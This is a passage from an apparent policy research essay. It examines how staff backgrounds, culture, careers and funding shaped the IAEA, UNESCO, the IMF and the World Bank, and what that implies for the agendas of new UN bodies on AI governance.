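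The same thing could easily happen with AI. Most countries cannot assess the most capable models for themselves. Officials could classify this inability as a shortage of skills, which calls for training and equipment, or as a gap in the world's defences, which calls for inspections and shared test results.

### How routines go wrong

Barnett and Finnemore use "pathology" to mean behaviour that undermines an organisation's stated aims and stems from its own culture. Staff may, for example, fit their goals to the procedures they already have. One observer found that World Bank officials kept their usual data collection and drew development goals from it, instead of choosing goals first and then gathering the data they needed. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission, and in Bosnia elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

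Staff also carry remedies from one place to another. In the Asian financial crises of the 1990s, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly as it had in Latin America, even though the Asian governments had not overspent. The IMF later admitted that this had made matters worse.

Exceptions can become routine without anyone deciding that they should. Barnett and Finnemore take this idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and suggest that something similar happened when the refugee agency gradually relaxed its conditions for sending people home. They offer this only as a likely example because they knew of no study that had looked for the pattern in an international organisation.

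Professional training can cut staff off from what is happening outside their organization. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew about the country, and found that the Bank had described a country with precisely the problems the Bank knew how to solve.

Barnett and Finnemore expect such failures to be worse where an organisation has a vague mission, little feedback on its results and a strong professional identity among its staff. The UN's AI bodies meet at least two of these conditions. The founding resolution of the Global Dialogue could justify putting either safety or development first. Nobody will know for years whether a report helped to prevent a catastrophe or a workshop helped a country to use AI well.

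Catherine Weaver's work on the World Bank adds that a new priority may change what staff tell outsiders much more than what they do. *Hypocrisy Trap* draws on several years of field research to explain this "organized hypocrisy" in the Bank's agenda on governance and corruption and in a reorganisation called the Strategic Compact. *The hypocrisy of the World Bank* (Weaver, 2024) later restates the argument, describing the gap between words and deeds as often predictable, rational and even desired. Organisations like the Bank have to satisfy groups that want incompatible things, and a promise to one group can let the organisation keep working for another.

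To find out which problem staff take seriously, one would have to look at budgets, promotions and how people spend their week, because these could differ from what the organization says in public. A secretariat working on AI could mention loss of control in every speech while renewing its project officers' contracts for completing training workshops. A testing office that promised poor countries access to its laboratories could still promote only the people who found dangerous abilities in frontier models.

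### The atomic agency's double mandate

The IAEA is a useful comparison for AI because its founding statute gives it the job of both promoting nuclear technology and guarding against its misuse. Its staff help countries use the technology in medicine, farming and power generation. They also run "safeguards", the inspections and accounting meant to show that nuclear material has not gone into weapons.

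Governments have argued about the balance between safeguards and promotional work for most of the IAEA's history. Safeguards became the largest programme in the late 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty required all countries without nuclear weapons to accept them. The regular budget that the agency proposed for 2024 and 2025 was €427.7 million a year, with 39 per cent for safeguards and 29 per cent for the three promotional programmes combined (Mayhew and Kirsten 2023, *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*). The split between promotional and other work is usually the main sticking point in budget negotiations. One representative of a developed country and one of a developing country chair the talks, as at the Global Dialogue.

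The budget shares leave out voluntary funding, which development projects and most of the agency's work on protecting nuclear material from terrorists depend on. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, explains why neither developing countries nor major donors will give way on this. Developing countries see the voluntary funding of development as a sign that their priority comes second. Major donors fear that if development projects moved into the regular budget, other members could block increases for safeguards unless development got equal ones. A 1981 compromise produced the odd idea of "assessed voluntary contributions", in which every member has a target but cannot be made to pay it. From 2005 to about 2014, spending on development projects varied between 50 and 69.5 per cent of spending on safeguards.

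The argument is also about the status of the agency's functions. When the external auditor described inspections and nuclear safety and security as the agency's core activities, the Group of 77 (2009), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, objected, telling the agency's budget committee that promotion was the main statutory function and that nuclear security was not a statutory function.

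Most of this recorded competition is between governments, each defending the departments it values. Rivalry among the staff is harder to establish. Findlay suggests only that some parts of the agency may not regard safeguards as its most important role, and that inspectors and analysts, or scientists and administrators, have somewhat different subcultures. An AI body that both tested dangerous models and spread access to useful ones would probably have similar budget fights, with each percentage point seen as a sign of the body's priorities.

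### What the inspectors did not look for

The clearest evidence of culture at the IAEA comes from inside its safeguards department. Before 1991, inspectors checked the nuclear material that governments had declared and did not search for hidden material or plants. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) recounts that after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a parallel nuclear fuel cycle (the plants that produce and process nuclear material) close to the sites they had been inspecting.

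The agency's agreements with countries covered all their nuclear material, so the mandate did not require this blind spot. One American veteran of the negotiations later asked what people had not understood about the word "all". At first the restriction came from states. The first head of the safeguards department recalled that in the 1970 negotiations governments treated any search for clandestine activities as out of the question.

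Over the following two decades, as memories of the negotiations faded, new staff took that instruction for granted and assumed they should deal only with declared material. A lawyer who joined the agency in 1985 was surprised that even the legal office assumed this. Findlay adds that many inspectors were engineers, who found it more satisfying to measure material than to speculate about what might be missing. The agency's rules also kept them from officially using press reports or intelligence that might have raised doubts.

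The language staff used also shaped what they saw as the problem. They described their task as detecting "diversion", a term from earlier American agreements about material that the United States had supplied. A secret plant that a country built for itself involved no diversion, so it did not fit that description.

Some of this testimony is probably coloured by hindsight, since witnesses gave most of it after 1991, when everyone knew what the inspectors had missed. Inspectors also believed, perhaps rightly, that states would object if they used their full powers, so state pressure persisted after the culture formed. But the lawyer's colleagues thought the law itself covered only declared material, and were not weighing up which governments might complain.

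An office that tests AI models could develop the same habit. If companies choose which models to submit, testers may become very good at examining those models and stop asking about systems that companies use only internally. They might then assume that the models they evaluate are the only ones that matter.

### UNESCO and bioethics

When UNESCO moved into bioethics, its staff took up a new field of science and described it in terms they already used. In *International bureaucracies' competence creep into bioethics*, Littoz-Monnet reconstructs the process from documents and interviews with officials. Member governments had shown little interest in international standards for genetics, and UNESCO lacked the necessary expertise. But its Director-General, a biochemist, worried that patents would turn the human genome into a commercial product.

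In 1993 UNESCO set up an International Bioethics Committee of 36 experts to prepare a legal text. Officials presented bioethics as a question of human rights, which they were already required to promote under UNESCO's constitution, so this was a safe way to bring the subject within UNESCO's remit. The committee drafted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which UNESCO adopted in 1997, and two more declarations followed in 2003 and 2005.

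Experts gave the secretariat knowledge and prestige it lacked. Most of the committee's members were scientists or doctors, including several Nobel laureates, and very few were ethicists. A former chair said that leaving the drafting to experts gave "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue". The Director-General chose the members from governments' nominations and prepared the committee's agenda in consultation with its officers. The UN's AI Panel, which elects its own chairs, is more independent of its secretariat.

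The declarations then created more work for the staff. UNESCO's (2017) evaluation of its own programme describes two global training schemes that grew out of the declarations, one to help countries set up bioethics committees and one to teach ethics.

Officials elsewhere in the UN approached the same subject differently. World Health Organization staff wrote technical guidelines on matters such as organ transplants and tuberculosis care. Food and Agriculture Organization staff concentrated on hunger, food security and agricultural genetics.

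This looks like strong evidence for culture, but the mandates of the three organisations would have predicted much the same result. Littoz-Monnet also puts more weight on strategy than on unspoken assumptions, and describes officials deliberately using experts to make a contested subject look technical. In an interview published by the Graduate Institute in 2020, she adds that an organisation's ability to expand does not depend solely on its fixed traits, because staff can bring in the expertise they need. The Director-General's own scientific interests also mattered. Culture probably explains the form of UNESCO's work better than why it began.

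### Two objections to cultural explanations

Critics can reasonably complain that culture can be used to explain any outcome once it is known. For example, it can be blamed when inspectors miss a secret programme, and a change in culture can be credited when they find the next one. Barnett and Finnemore call the link between culture and failure "probabilistic, not deterministic" and accept that demands from states can override it. Culture is also hard to observe. Findlay writes that the true assumptions of today's safeguards staff are unknown, and that only a proper survey with access to the staff would reveal them.

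Researchers can best defend a cultural explanation by collecting evidence of the culture separately from the outcome it should explain. Before a decision, they can record what colleagues tell a newcomer, which reports win praise and which professions fill the senior posts. At least one piece of evidence about nuclear inspectors' attitudes predates the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A study for the US government in 1982–83 noted a cartoon on an inspector's wall that compared safeguards to wetting oneself in a dark suit, which gives a warm feeling that nobody notices. The cartoon suggests that some staff doubted the value of their work, but not that they had a blind spot about secret plants.

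The influence of culture is easier to see where culture and mandate point in different directions. IAEA inspectors had a mandate covering all nuclear material but habitually checked only some of it, so the mandate alone cannot explain the habit. UNESCO's human-rights framing is weaker evidence of cultural influence because the mandate would have produced it too. Studies of recruitment at the IMF go further by measuring officials' backgrounds and then examining their decisions.

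The other objection is that some bodies change quickly, although the theory implies that culture changes slowly. UNESCO became a leading organisation in bioethics within about a decade, and the climate secretariat grew much bolder within a few years of the failed Copenhagen conference. *Internal Dynamics as Drivers of Change in International Organizations* (2023) traces changes in the World Bank's economics department to its own staff and professional groups. Culture can therefore drive change as well as hinder it, especially when a new profession gains influence inside an office.

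The IAEA's experience after 1991 suggests that some layers of an organization's culture change faster than others. Within a few years the agency had new legal powers, new procedures and a new official goal of checking that countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. But 30 years later, Findlay thought the assumptions of ordinary staff might not have changed to match. The reforms also followed an undeniable public failure, which most secretariats never experience.

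Findlay argues that an organisation's culture takes shape in its early years, which for the IAEA were the late 1950s and early 1960s. Its inspectors were still working within that culture three decades later. AI secretariats have no settled culture yet, so staff who join now will mostly work the way they learned to elsewhere.

### Four kinds of staff meet AI

Suppose a health ministry in a poor country asks an international body for advice on running a powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Officials from a telecommunications agency would probably ask about connections, data centres and whether the equipment and software work together. Officials trained in ethics and culture would ask whose languages and values the model reflects and whether patients have agreed to its use.

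Digital development staff would see a promising project and start planning the training. Security testers would ask whether someone could remove the model's safeguards and use it to help make a biological weapon, and might wish the developer had not released it. All four sets of questions are sensible, but they lead to different reports and items on next year's agenda.

The table shows how staff from each background would be expected to behave if the cultural argument is right, and the last column lists behaviour that would count against it. These are inferences from the older cases, not findings about any existing AI office.

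| Staff background | AI is mainly a problem of | Evidence they trust | Usual solution | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | Missing connections and systems that do not work together | Coverage figures, technical specifications | Standards and infrastructure | They propose limits on model capabilities before a technical standard exists |
| Ethics and culture | Threats to rights, dignity and diversity | Expert opinion, public consultation | Declarations and national committees | They put tests for dangerous abilities ahead of statements of principle |
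| Digital development | Countries left behind | Rates of use, numbers of people trained | Projects, training and funds | They advise a country to delay adoption because of a risk no user has yet met |
| Security testing | Dangerous abilities and loss of control | Test results, incident reports | Evaluations, thresholds and restricted access | They spend most of their budget on countries with no frontier developers |

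Probably only the security testers would put catastrophic risk first without prompting. Ethics staff would share some of their concern about human control but would probably treat it as one principle among several. Telecommunications and development staff would be more likely to see safety as a condition for wider use, because people do not adopt systems they distrust. A secretariat staffed mainly from existing UN agencies would therefore lean towards development and access, even if none of its officials dismissed frontier risk.

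Each group could also repeat an older mistake. Ethics staff might treat the adoption of a declaration as success, much as UN officials did with the holding of elections. Development staff might take a training course that worked in one country to another where the real obstacle is a lack of electricity.

Mixing the four groups might not produce a balanced agenda. At the refugee agency, lawyers in the protection division insisted on refugees' rights, while the regional bureaus were more willing to accept risky returns for a peace agreement or good relations with governments. Barnett and Finnemore use the case to show that such disagreements can lead to contradictory policies, because hierarchy rarely settles them completely. In a small AI secretariat with a report due in three months, the easiest compromise would be to give every group its own chapter, and the order of the chapters might then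 depend on which group had the most staff or the most senior official.

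## Recruitment and the evidence that backgrounds matter

The AI secretariats are filling their first posts with people who learned their work elsewhere. Their backgrounds matter for the agenda only if different recruits would have produced different work, which is hard to establish. An office full of security testers may work on security because of its staff, or it may have hired them because governments had already told it to work on security. The ideal test would assign people to the same job at random and compare their work.

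No international body runs an experiment to test whether staff backgrounds matter. The IMF and the World Bank come closest, because they put a named official in charge of each country or project, move these officials between posts and publish many of the documents they produce. Most of the careful evidence therefore comes from lenders.

### Economists and capital controls

Capital controls are rules that limit how much money people and companies can move into or out of a country. The IMF's founding treaty lets governments use them, but in the mid-1980s the IMF's staff began to encourage governments to remove them. In *Normative change from within*, Chwieroth (2008) points out that the staff started without active encouragement from the IMF's management or member states. The usual explanation, by contrast, is pressure from the "Wall Street-Treasury complex", meaning American finance and the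 US Treasury.

In *Capital ideas*, Chwieroth uses archives, interviews and a survey to trace the IMF's approach to capital controls from the 1940s to 2009. Staff argued vigorously about whether controls were legitimate. The balance of opinion shifted as newer economists, taught in graduate school to distrust controls, replaced older colleagues. The IMF's advice changed, although its rules barely did.

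This is a good long-run account of how recruitment can change an international body, but it covers only one organisation, and economists elsewhere were changing their minds at the same time. Chwieroth also coded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers in emerging economies. He argues that governments opened up to foreign capital partly because coherent teams of neoliberal economists, who favour free markets and a limited role for the state, had taken charge of policy. The IMF's recruits and the ministers they advised had often learned the same economics, so it is hard to say how much change the recruits caused by themselves. Member states that didn't ask for the new advice may also have been happy with it.

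The staff's views could still change after their training. In December 2012 the IMF published a new position in which it accepted some capital controls and acknowledged that capital flows carry risks, as IPS reported in *IMF Shift on Capital Controls Belies "Pro-Liberalisation Bias"* (2012). The rethinking had taken three years, too short a time for a new generation of economists to have taken over, so the global financial crisis is a more likely cause.

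In *Playing Favorites*, Nelson (2014) used biographical details of more than 2,000 policymakers in ninety developing countries to estimate what share of each government's top economic officials were neoliberals, like most IMF staff. He then compared the terms of 486 IMF programmes between 1980 and 2000. Where neoliberals held more of the top posts, loans were larger and came with fewer conditions, and the IMF was more willing to overlook conditions that the government had failed to meet.

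Nelson argues that officials trust people who think as they do. But a government run by neoliberals may already have made the reforms the IMF wanted, leaving it less to demand. Nelson also inferred beliefs from careers and assumed that the IMF's outlook stayed the same for twenty years. His results suggest that staff favour like-minded governments, but they can't show what would happen if the IMF hired different staff.

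### The same job in different hands

An IMF mission chief leads the small team that negotiates a loan with a government and drafts the conditions attached to it. Chiefs usually spend two or three years on a country before moving to another. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents member states, has to approve the conditions but rarely redrafts them.

Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, compare this arrangement to a court. Judges hear many cases, so a researcher can identify the severe ones and check whether defendants who happen to get them receive longer sentences. They traced 835 mission chiefs between 1980 and 2016 and hand-coded the text of 15,790 loan conditions.

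For each chief they measured whether countries received more or fewer conditions than one would expect from the country's own average and the average for that year. They always left out the country whose programme they wanted to explain. One chief, for example, worked on Jamaica, then Chile, then Argentina. If Jamaica and Chile had both received more conditions than expected, the prediction was that Argentina would too. In simplified form:

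log(number of conditions) = country effect + year effect + β × (the chief's record in other countries)

Lang and colleagues estimate β at a little over 0.06. If it were zero, a chief's record elsewhere would not help predict the conditions in the current programme. A chief whose record was one standard deviation above the mean set 6 to 7 per cent more conditions, or about two extra in a typical programme. If records follow a bell curve, such a chief would be tougher than about five in six.

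Chiefs had no detectable effect on the number of conditions about debt, finance, or trade and exchange rates, which nearly every programme includes in a fairly standard form. They affected conditions on privatisation, social and labour policy, and taxes. A chief with a record one standard deviation more favourable to tax rises included 12.7 per cent more tax conditions, and the equivalent figure for market-opening reforms was 5.3 per cent. Chiefs' leanings on spending limits made no measurable difference. Staff seem to have had the most discretion where the organisation had no standard approach.

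Haiti shows how large this effect can be in one country. Its 2006 programme, under a chief with a left-leaning record, contained no market-opening conditions. A chief with a right-leaning record took over in 2007 and added five, all about privatising state companies, including the port authority and a bank. That chief left the next year, and under a left-leaning successor there was one such condition in 2008 and none in 2009. Lang and colleagues picked Haiti as an illustration, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

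The estimates would mislead if the IMF deliberately sent tougher chiefs to countries in deeper trouble. Lang and colleagues checked whether a country's economic and political situation predicted the record of its next chief, and it did not. Managers may still choose chiefs using knowledge of a country that isn't in the data. It is also not entirely clear what the records measure. A chief who adds privatisation to every programme may believe in free markets, or may have handled one successful privatisation and become good at designing them.

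Adding the identity of the mission chief to the study's model raised the share of variation it explained from 44.4 to 60.9 per cent. That increase overstates the chiefs' influence, because a model with a separate term for each chief and only 1,110 yearly observations would fit better even if chiefs made no difference. The estimate of 6 or 7 per cent is safer because it comes from using each chief's record in one set of countries to predict what happens in another.

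Lang and colleagues also argue that staff's personal leanings stop mattering when the lead state cares about the outcome. They split borrowers by how often they vote with the United States in the UN General Assembly. The estimated effect of a chief's record was 0.064 among the half that votes with it more often and 0.115 among the rest, and only the second estimate was statistically significant. But the difference is about 0.05, with a standard error of roughly the same size, so chance could easily have produced it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that powerful members limit staff's discretion.

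The chiefs' education predicted the conditions they set. American economists distinguish "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago, which were sceptical of government intervention, from "saltwater" departments near the coasts, such as Harvard, which were friendlier to it. Chiefs from saltwater departments set roughly 13 per cent fewer spending limits and 10 per cent fewer market-opening conditions than chiefs from other universities. Chiefs from freshwater departments did not differ from the rest. The IMF's usual programme already resembled what Chicago taught, so a Chicago graduate who followed it would not stand out.

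### Women project leaders at the World Bank

One or more task team leaders design each World Bank project with the borrowing government. Since the 1990s the Bank has told staff to consider the different needs of women and men in every project, a policy known as gender mainstreaming. Heinzel, Weaver and Jorgensen (2024), in *Bureaucratic Representation and Gender Mainstreaming in International Organizations*, asked whether the policy worked differently when women led the project.

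The analysis used the Bank's own index, which runs from 0 to 3. A project earns one point each for analysing gender issues, including actions that address them and measuring the results. Across 2,076 projects, those led by women were no more likely than others to do at least one of the three. But the average project would score about 19 per cent higher on the full index if a woman led it.

Heinzel and colleagues attribute the difference to what staff must do to get a project past the Bank's board. All staff include something about gender because the board expects it, but the board does not usually examine how substantial it is, so the formal policy secured only a minimum. Going further takes extra work, sometimes against the wishes of the borrowing government, so it depends on whether the project leader thinks it worthwhile.

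Something similar could happen with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its seven topics guarantee that every meeting will cover safety and capacity gaps, but not that anyone on the staff will spend weeks finding good evidence on either.

The main difficulty with the study is that women may have chosen, or been assigned by managers, projects that would have covered gender anyway. Heinzel and colleagues adjusted for how much of each project was explicitly about gender and for the leader's earlier experience with such projects. They also used the number of leaders on a project as an instrument, a variable that changes the chance of having a woman in charge but should not otherwise affect the outcome. Each additional leader raised the chance that at least one was a woman by about 15 percentage points.

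This works only if having more leaders does not itself add gender content, which is doubtful because a project with three leaders has more people available for the optional work, whoever they are. Heinzel and colleagues adjusted for project budget, which helps but does not remove the doubt.

In a survey experiment, 178 task team leaders rated invented projects on a scale from 1 to 10. Men and women agreed that targets for women would help a project win approval, but women rated the effect on development of projects with these targets 0.6 points higher than men did. Only 7.6 per cent of those invited replied, and they may have had stronger opinions about the subject than their colleagues.

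Experience mattered as well as identity. In an exploratory test, men who had run gender-focused projects addressed gender in slightly more depth than women who had not, and women with that experience addressed it in the most depth. A recruiter who wanted more attention to gender would therefore learn a good deal from an applicant's previous projects.

### Concern that travels with staff

The IMF regularly reviews each member's economy and publishes the findings in an Article IV report. Few of these reports mentioned climate change in the 2000s, but the number of countries whose reports mentioned it grew nearly fivefold between 2010 and 2018. The IMF's largest members disagreed about climate policy throughout this period, so pressure from them is not an obvious explanation for the increase.

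In *Climate Cascades*, Clark and Zucker think concern about climate spread through the staff. They followed 73 officials, nearly all of them resident representatives, who live in a country for about two years before moving to another. An official posted to a low-lying island may see a cyclone wreck the economy and conclude that climate is part of the job. That official still writes about climate at the next posting, even if the country is much less exposed.

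To test the idea, the study compared each official with himself or herself over time. The timing of a storm or drought is close to random, and the IMF cannot arrange for a particular official to be there when one strikes. About eight more climate disasters (one standard deviation) raised the probability that an official had begun to mention climate by around four percentage points. Adjusting for the country's wealth, politics and relations with the United States reduced the estimate to just over three points.

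This is a small effect for eight disasters. The sample was also limited to officials who mentioned climate at some point, so the result is about when they started mentioning it and cannot show whether they would otherwise have ignored it.

The second test produced a larger estimate. When a country received a representative who had mentioned climate in an earlier posting, the chance that its next report would mention it rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. This nearly doubled the usual rate, as only 16 per cent of reports mentioned climate between 2010 and 2018. The test compared reports from the same country, which rules out the possibility that these officials were just moving from one vulnerable place to another.

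Some officials may have cared about climate all along. But the results held when Clark and Zucker dropped the 12 per cent of officials who had mentioned it in their first year abroad, and when they adjusted for who was managing director and for climate policies in the IMF's largest member states. Another weakness is that resident representatives help with the reports, but visiting mission chiefs often lead the drafting. A report can also mention climate without giving it any priority.

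Clark and Zucker interviewed several officials to check whether the account was plausible. A senior official remembered standing on a bridge in a small island country in 2001, a few feet above the sea, while a local regulator explained that this was the highest point on the island. Concern about climate had spread widely, but not everyone was persuaded. Another official, who had until recently held a senior post, still thought climate was outside the IMF's mandate.

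The IMF made this change official in 2021, when it adopted a climate strategy and committed itself to hiring more economists with climate expertise, according to *The IMF and the Green Transition*. An opinion piece in Encompass, *The IMF cannot afford to sideline climate*, complains that the IMF has since become cautious in response to the American position. Staff had brought climate onto the agenda while the large members were divided, but that did not protect it once the United States objected strongly.

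### Did they arrive with these views or learn them?

An organisation's staff may share an outlook because of selection or socialisation. Selection means that people who already held the outlook applied or got the job. Socialisation means that staff acquired it from colleagues, training and daily work after they arrived.

The effects of recruitment are easy to confuse with those of socialisation. Suppose 40 per cent of an AI office's newcomers think frontier risk should come first, against 70 per cent of those who have been there ten years. Socialisation could explain the gap, but so could the departure of people who disagreed, or different recruitment a decade ago. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time or find out what they thought before they joined.

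The European Commission should be a good place to find socialisation, because it is unusually independent of governments and part of its job is to defend common European interests. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, reasoned that if the Commission could not socialise its officials, few other international organisations would. Surveys of its top permanent officials from 1996 and 2002 showed fairly high support for supranational norms, roughly the belief that common European institutions should have authority above national governments. This support owed more to the officials' earlier experience in their own countries, for example in national ministries and political parties, than to their time in the Commission.

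Surveys of top officials leave out everyone who resigned or never reached the top, so they provide little evidence about junior staff in their first years. Other researchers have since found that working for the Commission changes officials' values, and that the size of the change depends on the age at which they joined. The evidence for selection is therefore strong but not conclusive.

The IMF evidence mostly points the same way. Lang and colleagues looked for signs that mission chiefs' leanings changed during their careers. They found some hints of change in the raw data, but none were statistically significant, even though the IMF works hard to make its staff apply the same policies everywhere. A lasting link between university and behaviour does not prove that the university caused the behaviour. As they note, somebody critical of free markets might never have applied to Chicago. Recruiters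 can use the degree to predict behaviour either way, but sending existing staff on a course may not produce the same behaviour if the university didn't cause it.

Two of the other findings look more like learning on the job. The officials in Clark and Zucker's study began to write about climate after living through disasters. At the World Bank, Heinzel and colleagues found that projects addressed gender in more depth in sectors that had recently appointed more women, even after controlling for whether a woman led the project. A rise of nine percentage points in women's share of appointments made about as much difference as having a woman lead the project. They call this contagion, although sectors that appoint more women may also be changing in other ways.

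These results may differ because experience can teach staff to notice a new problem more easily than it changes their idea of a good solution. The climate and gender studies measured whether a subject came up and how much work staff put into it. The research on IMF conditions and the Commission survey measured preferences about markets and about where authority should lie, which are closer to political convictions. This is only an inference, because the studies cover different organisations and periods.

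If it is right, an AI engineer who spent a year with a health ministry in Malawi would come back and talk about clinics and power cuts in meetings. That would change the agenda, even though the engineer would probably still want to solve the problem by testing the model.

### Why a passport is not a profession

Governments usually argue about the nationality of staff and rarely about their education. A government can count its nationals among senior officials much more easily than it can assess the officials' ideas.

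*Who Runs the International System*, by Novosad and Werker, counts the nationalities of senior officials in the UN Secretariat. The most over-represented countries are small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all help predict which countries get the posts, even after allowing for the UN Charter's requirement of competence and integrity. Each country's share of the posts changes slowly. Judged by the nationalities of its senior officials, the Secretariat has become less close to the United States over the years, but it is still closer than the world as a whole is.

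That method treats each post as a share of influence for the holder's home country. This may often be right, since governments would hardly compete for the posts otherwise. But Novosad and Werker counted posts rather than decisions, and the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from their home governments.

Parizek and Stephen (2021) examined 35 bodies in the UN system from 1997 to 2015 and found that their staff had become more representative of the world's population, mainly by reducing the share from powerful states. They attribute this to growing pressure on international organisations to look like the people they serve. The shift was strongest in large organisations that attract much public and political attention. A small AI unit inside a big secretariat may avoid much of this pressure, unless governments watch it because it works on AI.

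Emerging powers have gained fewer secretariat posts than one might expect from their economic growth. In *The long march through the institutions*, Parizek and Stephen studied the staffing of the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the UN system over two decades, focusing on Brazil, Russia, India and China. They found that some posts had moved from established to emerging powers, but the gap between the two groups remained very large. India did best of the four, while China gained few extra staff despite its economic rise.

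None of this shows what the officials did in office. Nationality probably predicts some things well. An official from Ghana is more likely than one from Finland to know whom to call in Accra, what a regional hospital can afford and which proposals African governments will find insulting. Some officials may also favour the policies of a government that helped them get the job. Governments may trust a secretariat more when it employs their own nationals, which is a reason to recruit from many countries even if doing so doesn't change any of the secretariat's documents.

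Professional training predicts different things from nationality, such as which evidence an official finds convincing and which remedy comes to mind first. IMF staff of different nationalities have often had similar training. Most have economics degrees, often from American universities, so the organisation could recruit from many more countries and still hire people who had read the same textbooks. Yet similar backgrounds did not always lead to similar decisions. Saltwater and freshwater chiefs wrote different loan conditions, although they shared a profession and often had degrees from the same country.

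For an AI body, this means that staff of many nationalities could still have a narrow range of experience. A Kenyan, a Brazilian and a Korean who all worked for the same Californian laboratory would satisfy most governments' idea of balance, but they might share a view of the main danger. French staff who came from a telecoms regulator, a cybersecurity agency and a medical charity could disagree widely.

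### What carries over to AI bodies

IMF and World Bank staff have powers that officials at AI bodies lack. An IMF mission chief drafts the conditions a government must meet to receive money, and a World Bank project leader helps decide how the Bank spends its money. The AI bodies mainly produce reports, summaries and meetings, which governments are free to ignore. Their staff can still influence those texts, but there is no reason to expect effects as large as those researchers measured at the IMF.

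Responsibility is also less clear in an AI secretariat. Researchers could link loan conditions to individuals because the IMF puts a single person in charge. Several officials, experts and consultants will have worked on most of an AI secretariat's documents, and Lang and colleagues say they do not know how individual leanings play out in teams. Opposing leanings in a mixed team may cancel each other out, or one confident person may win most of the arguments, particularly if the others know less about the models.

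Heinzel and colleagues doubt that their findings extend to security and defence, where lower-level staff have less freedom, or to organisations that have few staff and whose output is controlled by their members. Frontier AI increasingly resembles a security subject, and most AI secretariats are small. As with staff influence in the environmental treaties, staff backgrounds will therefore probably matter more on access than on frontier risk.

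The AI bodies have little established practice, which could make staff backgrounds matter more there than at the lenders. IMF mission chiefs made no visible difference where a standard set of conditions existed, but the AI bodies have hardly any standard forms yet. Whoever writes the first template for reporting a loss-of-control incident, or for judging whether a country is ready to use AI in its clinics, will have much more freedom than the people who later fill it in.

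The size of an organisation also affects how much one person's background matters. Among hundreds of mission chiefs, a severe official in one country and a lenient one in another roughly balance out, so the organisation's overall output changes little. But in an office of ten people, if the only specialist in model evaluation leaves and a specialist in digital skills takes the job, the office may lose all of its ability to discuss dangerous capabilities with a laboratory. The effect is also nearly impossible to measure in such a small office, because a single departure, however important, is too little evidence to generalise from.

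The climate study's findings are harder to apply to AI because they depended on a system that moves officials from country to country, and the main AI bodies have no comparable network of postings. Their staff will mostly learn about AI from papers, visiting experts and previous employers. An official in Geneva can read about a chatbot that gives wrong dosages in Hausa, but will not live for two years in a town where people rely on it. Most officials will not see a frontier model misbehave first-hand unless they have worked in a laboratory or a testing institute. Whichever of these problems recruits have already experienced will probably remain more vivid to them than the other.

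Recruiters would also need something more specific than a job title. At the IMF, the category "economist" was too broad to predict much, and the department where an economist had studied was more informative. "AI expert" is probably broader still. One person with a doctorate in machine learning may have spent the past five years on agents that deceive their supervisors, and another on speech recognition for languages with little written text. They would bring very different problems to the same job.

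## Careers, contracts and money

Officials' backgrounds help explain which problems they notice, but whether they spend a year on one also depends on their contracts and the available funding. A specialist in model testing whose contract ends in December may well move to whatever work the office can fund in January, even if that is a training course.

### What staff stand to gain or lose

The UN's Staff Rules provide for three kinds of contract. A temporary appointment lasts less than a year, a fixed-term appointment lasts one to five years at a time, and a continuing appointment has no end date. Staff on fixed-term contracts have no right to expect renewal, however long they have served. To renew them, managers need to be satisfied with their work and have money to pay them. For an extra-budgetary post, that money depends on a donor.

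To be promoted, UN Secretariat staff usually have to apply for an advertised vacancy at a higher grade, so they need achievements that a selection panel in another department will recognise. It is easier to list a workshop for 400 civil servants on an application than to show that one's work prevented a catastrophe. This favours work on widening access to AI, though a widely read report on an AI incident would also help a career.

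Staff also need their office to survive. Liu argues in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* that officials want secure jobs and a part in work that matters, and that both depend on whether the lead state still finds the organisation useful. Senior managers therefore look for subjects the lead state is starting to care about, then hire for them without waiting for instructions.

Liu interviewed 14 people, half of them in senior positions, with experience at 11 organisations. A former senior IMF official said the organisation moved into climate and health because it would "always need to be relevant". At the International Labour Organization, a senior leader favoured climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". World Bank economists had some freedom to explore ideas, but managers considered the main shareholders when choosing which ideas to promote.

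At the Caribbean Development Bank, many member governments and staff wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada was not interested, so it was hard to get the idea onto the agenda. Canada did care about gender, and the bank's work on gender grew.

Staff can also misjudge what the lead state wants. American officials repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization against climate work unrelated to labour, and in 2023 a US Treasury official said the IMF should not try to be expert on climate, although the Biden administration supported climate cooperation. Liu takes such complaints as evidence that staff started the work themselves. The complaints also suggest that staff may have had other motives, such as the concern about climate that IMF officials picked up in vulnerable countries. None of the 14 interviewees came from a body that deals mainly with AI.

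### Measuring priorities with job adverts

A job advert commits an organisation to paying somebody, while its leaders can mention AI in a speech without spending anything. Liu therefore collected 630,500 adverts that 234 intergovernmental organisations published between 2007 and 2024. More than a third came from the UN itself. Human resources officers told Liu that adverts have to describe the duties accurately because misleading ones attract the wrong candidates. Governments usually approve the budget and the number of posts but give little attention to the content of each advert.

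Liu sorted 3,106 adverts by hand and used them to train RoBERTa, a language model, to sort the rest into 27 categories, including AI and routine administration. Liu split adverts that fitted several categories equally between them, so one that covered agriculture, development and trade counted as a third of a job in each. Liu then removed administrative work and averaged each organisation's adverts over three months to get the share of its new work that went to each subject.

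The shares add up to 100 per cent, so when one subject's share grows, the combined share of the others shrinks. An IMF official complained to Liu that "these new climate economist hires are blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists.

To test whether organisations follow their lead state, the member with the largest economy, Liu compared hiring before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which suddenly made AI a pressing subject for governments. Liu measured the lead state's interest in AI by whether its speeches in the UN General Assembly mentioned AI more often after the release.

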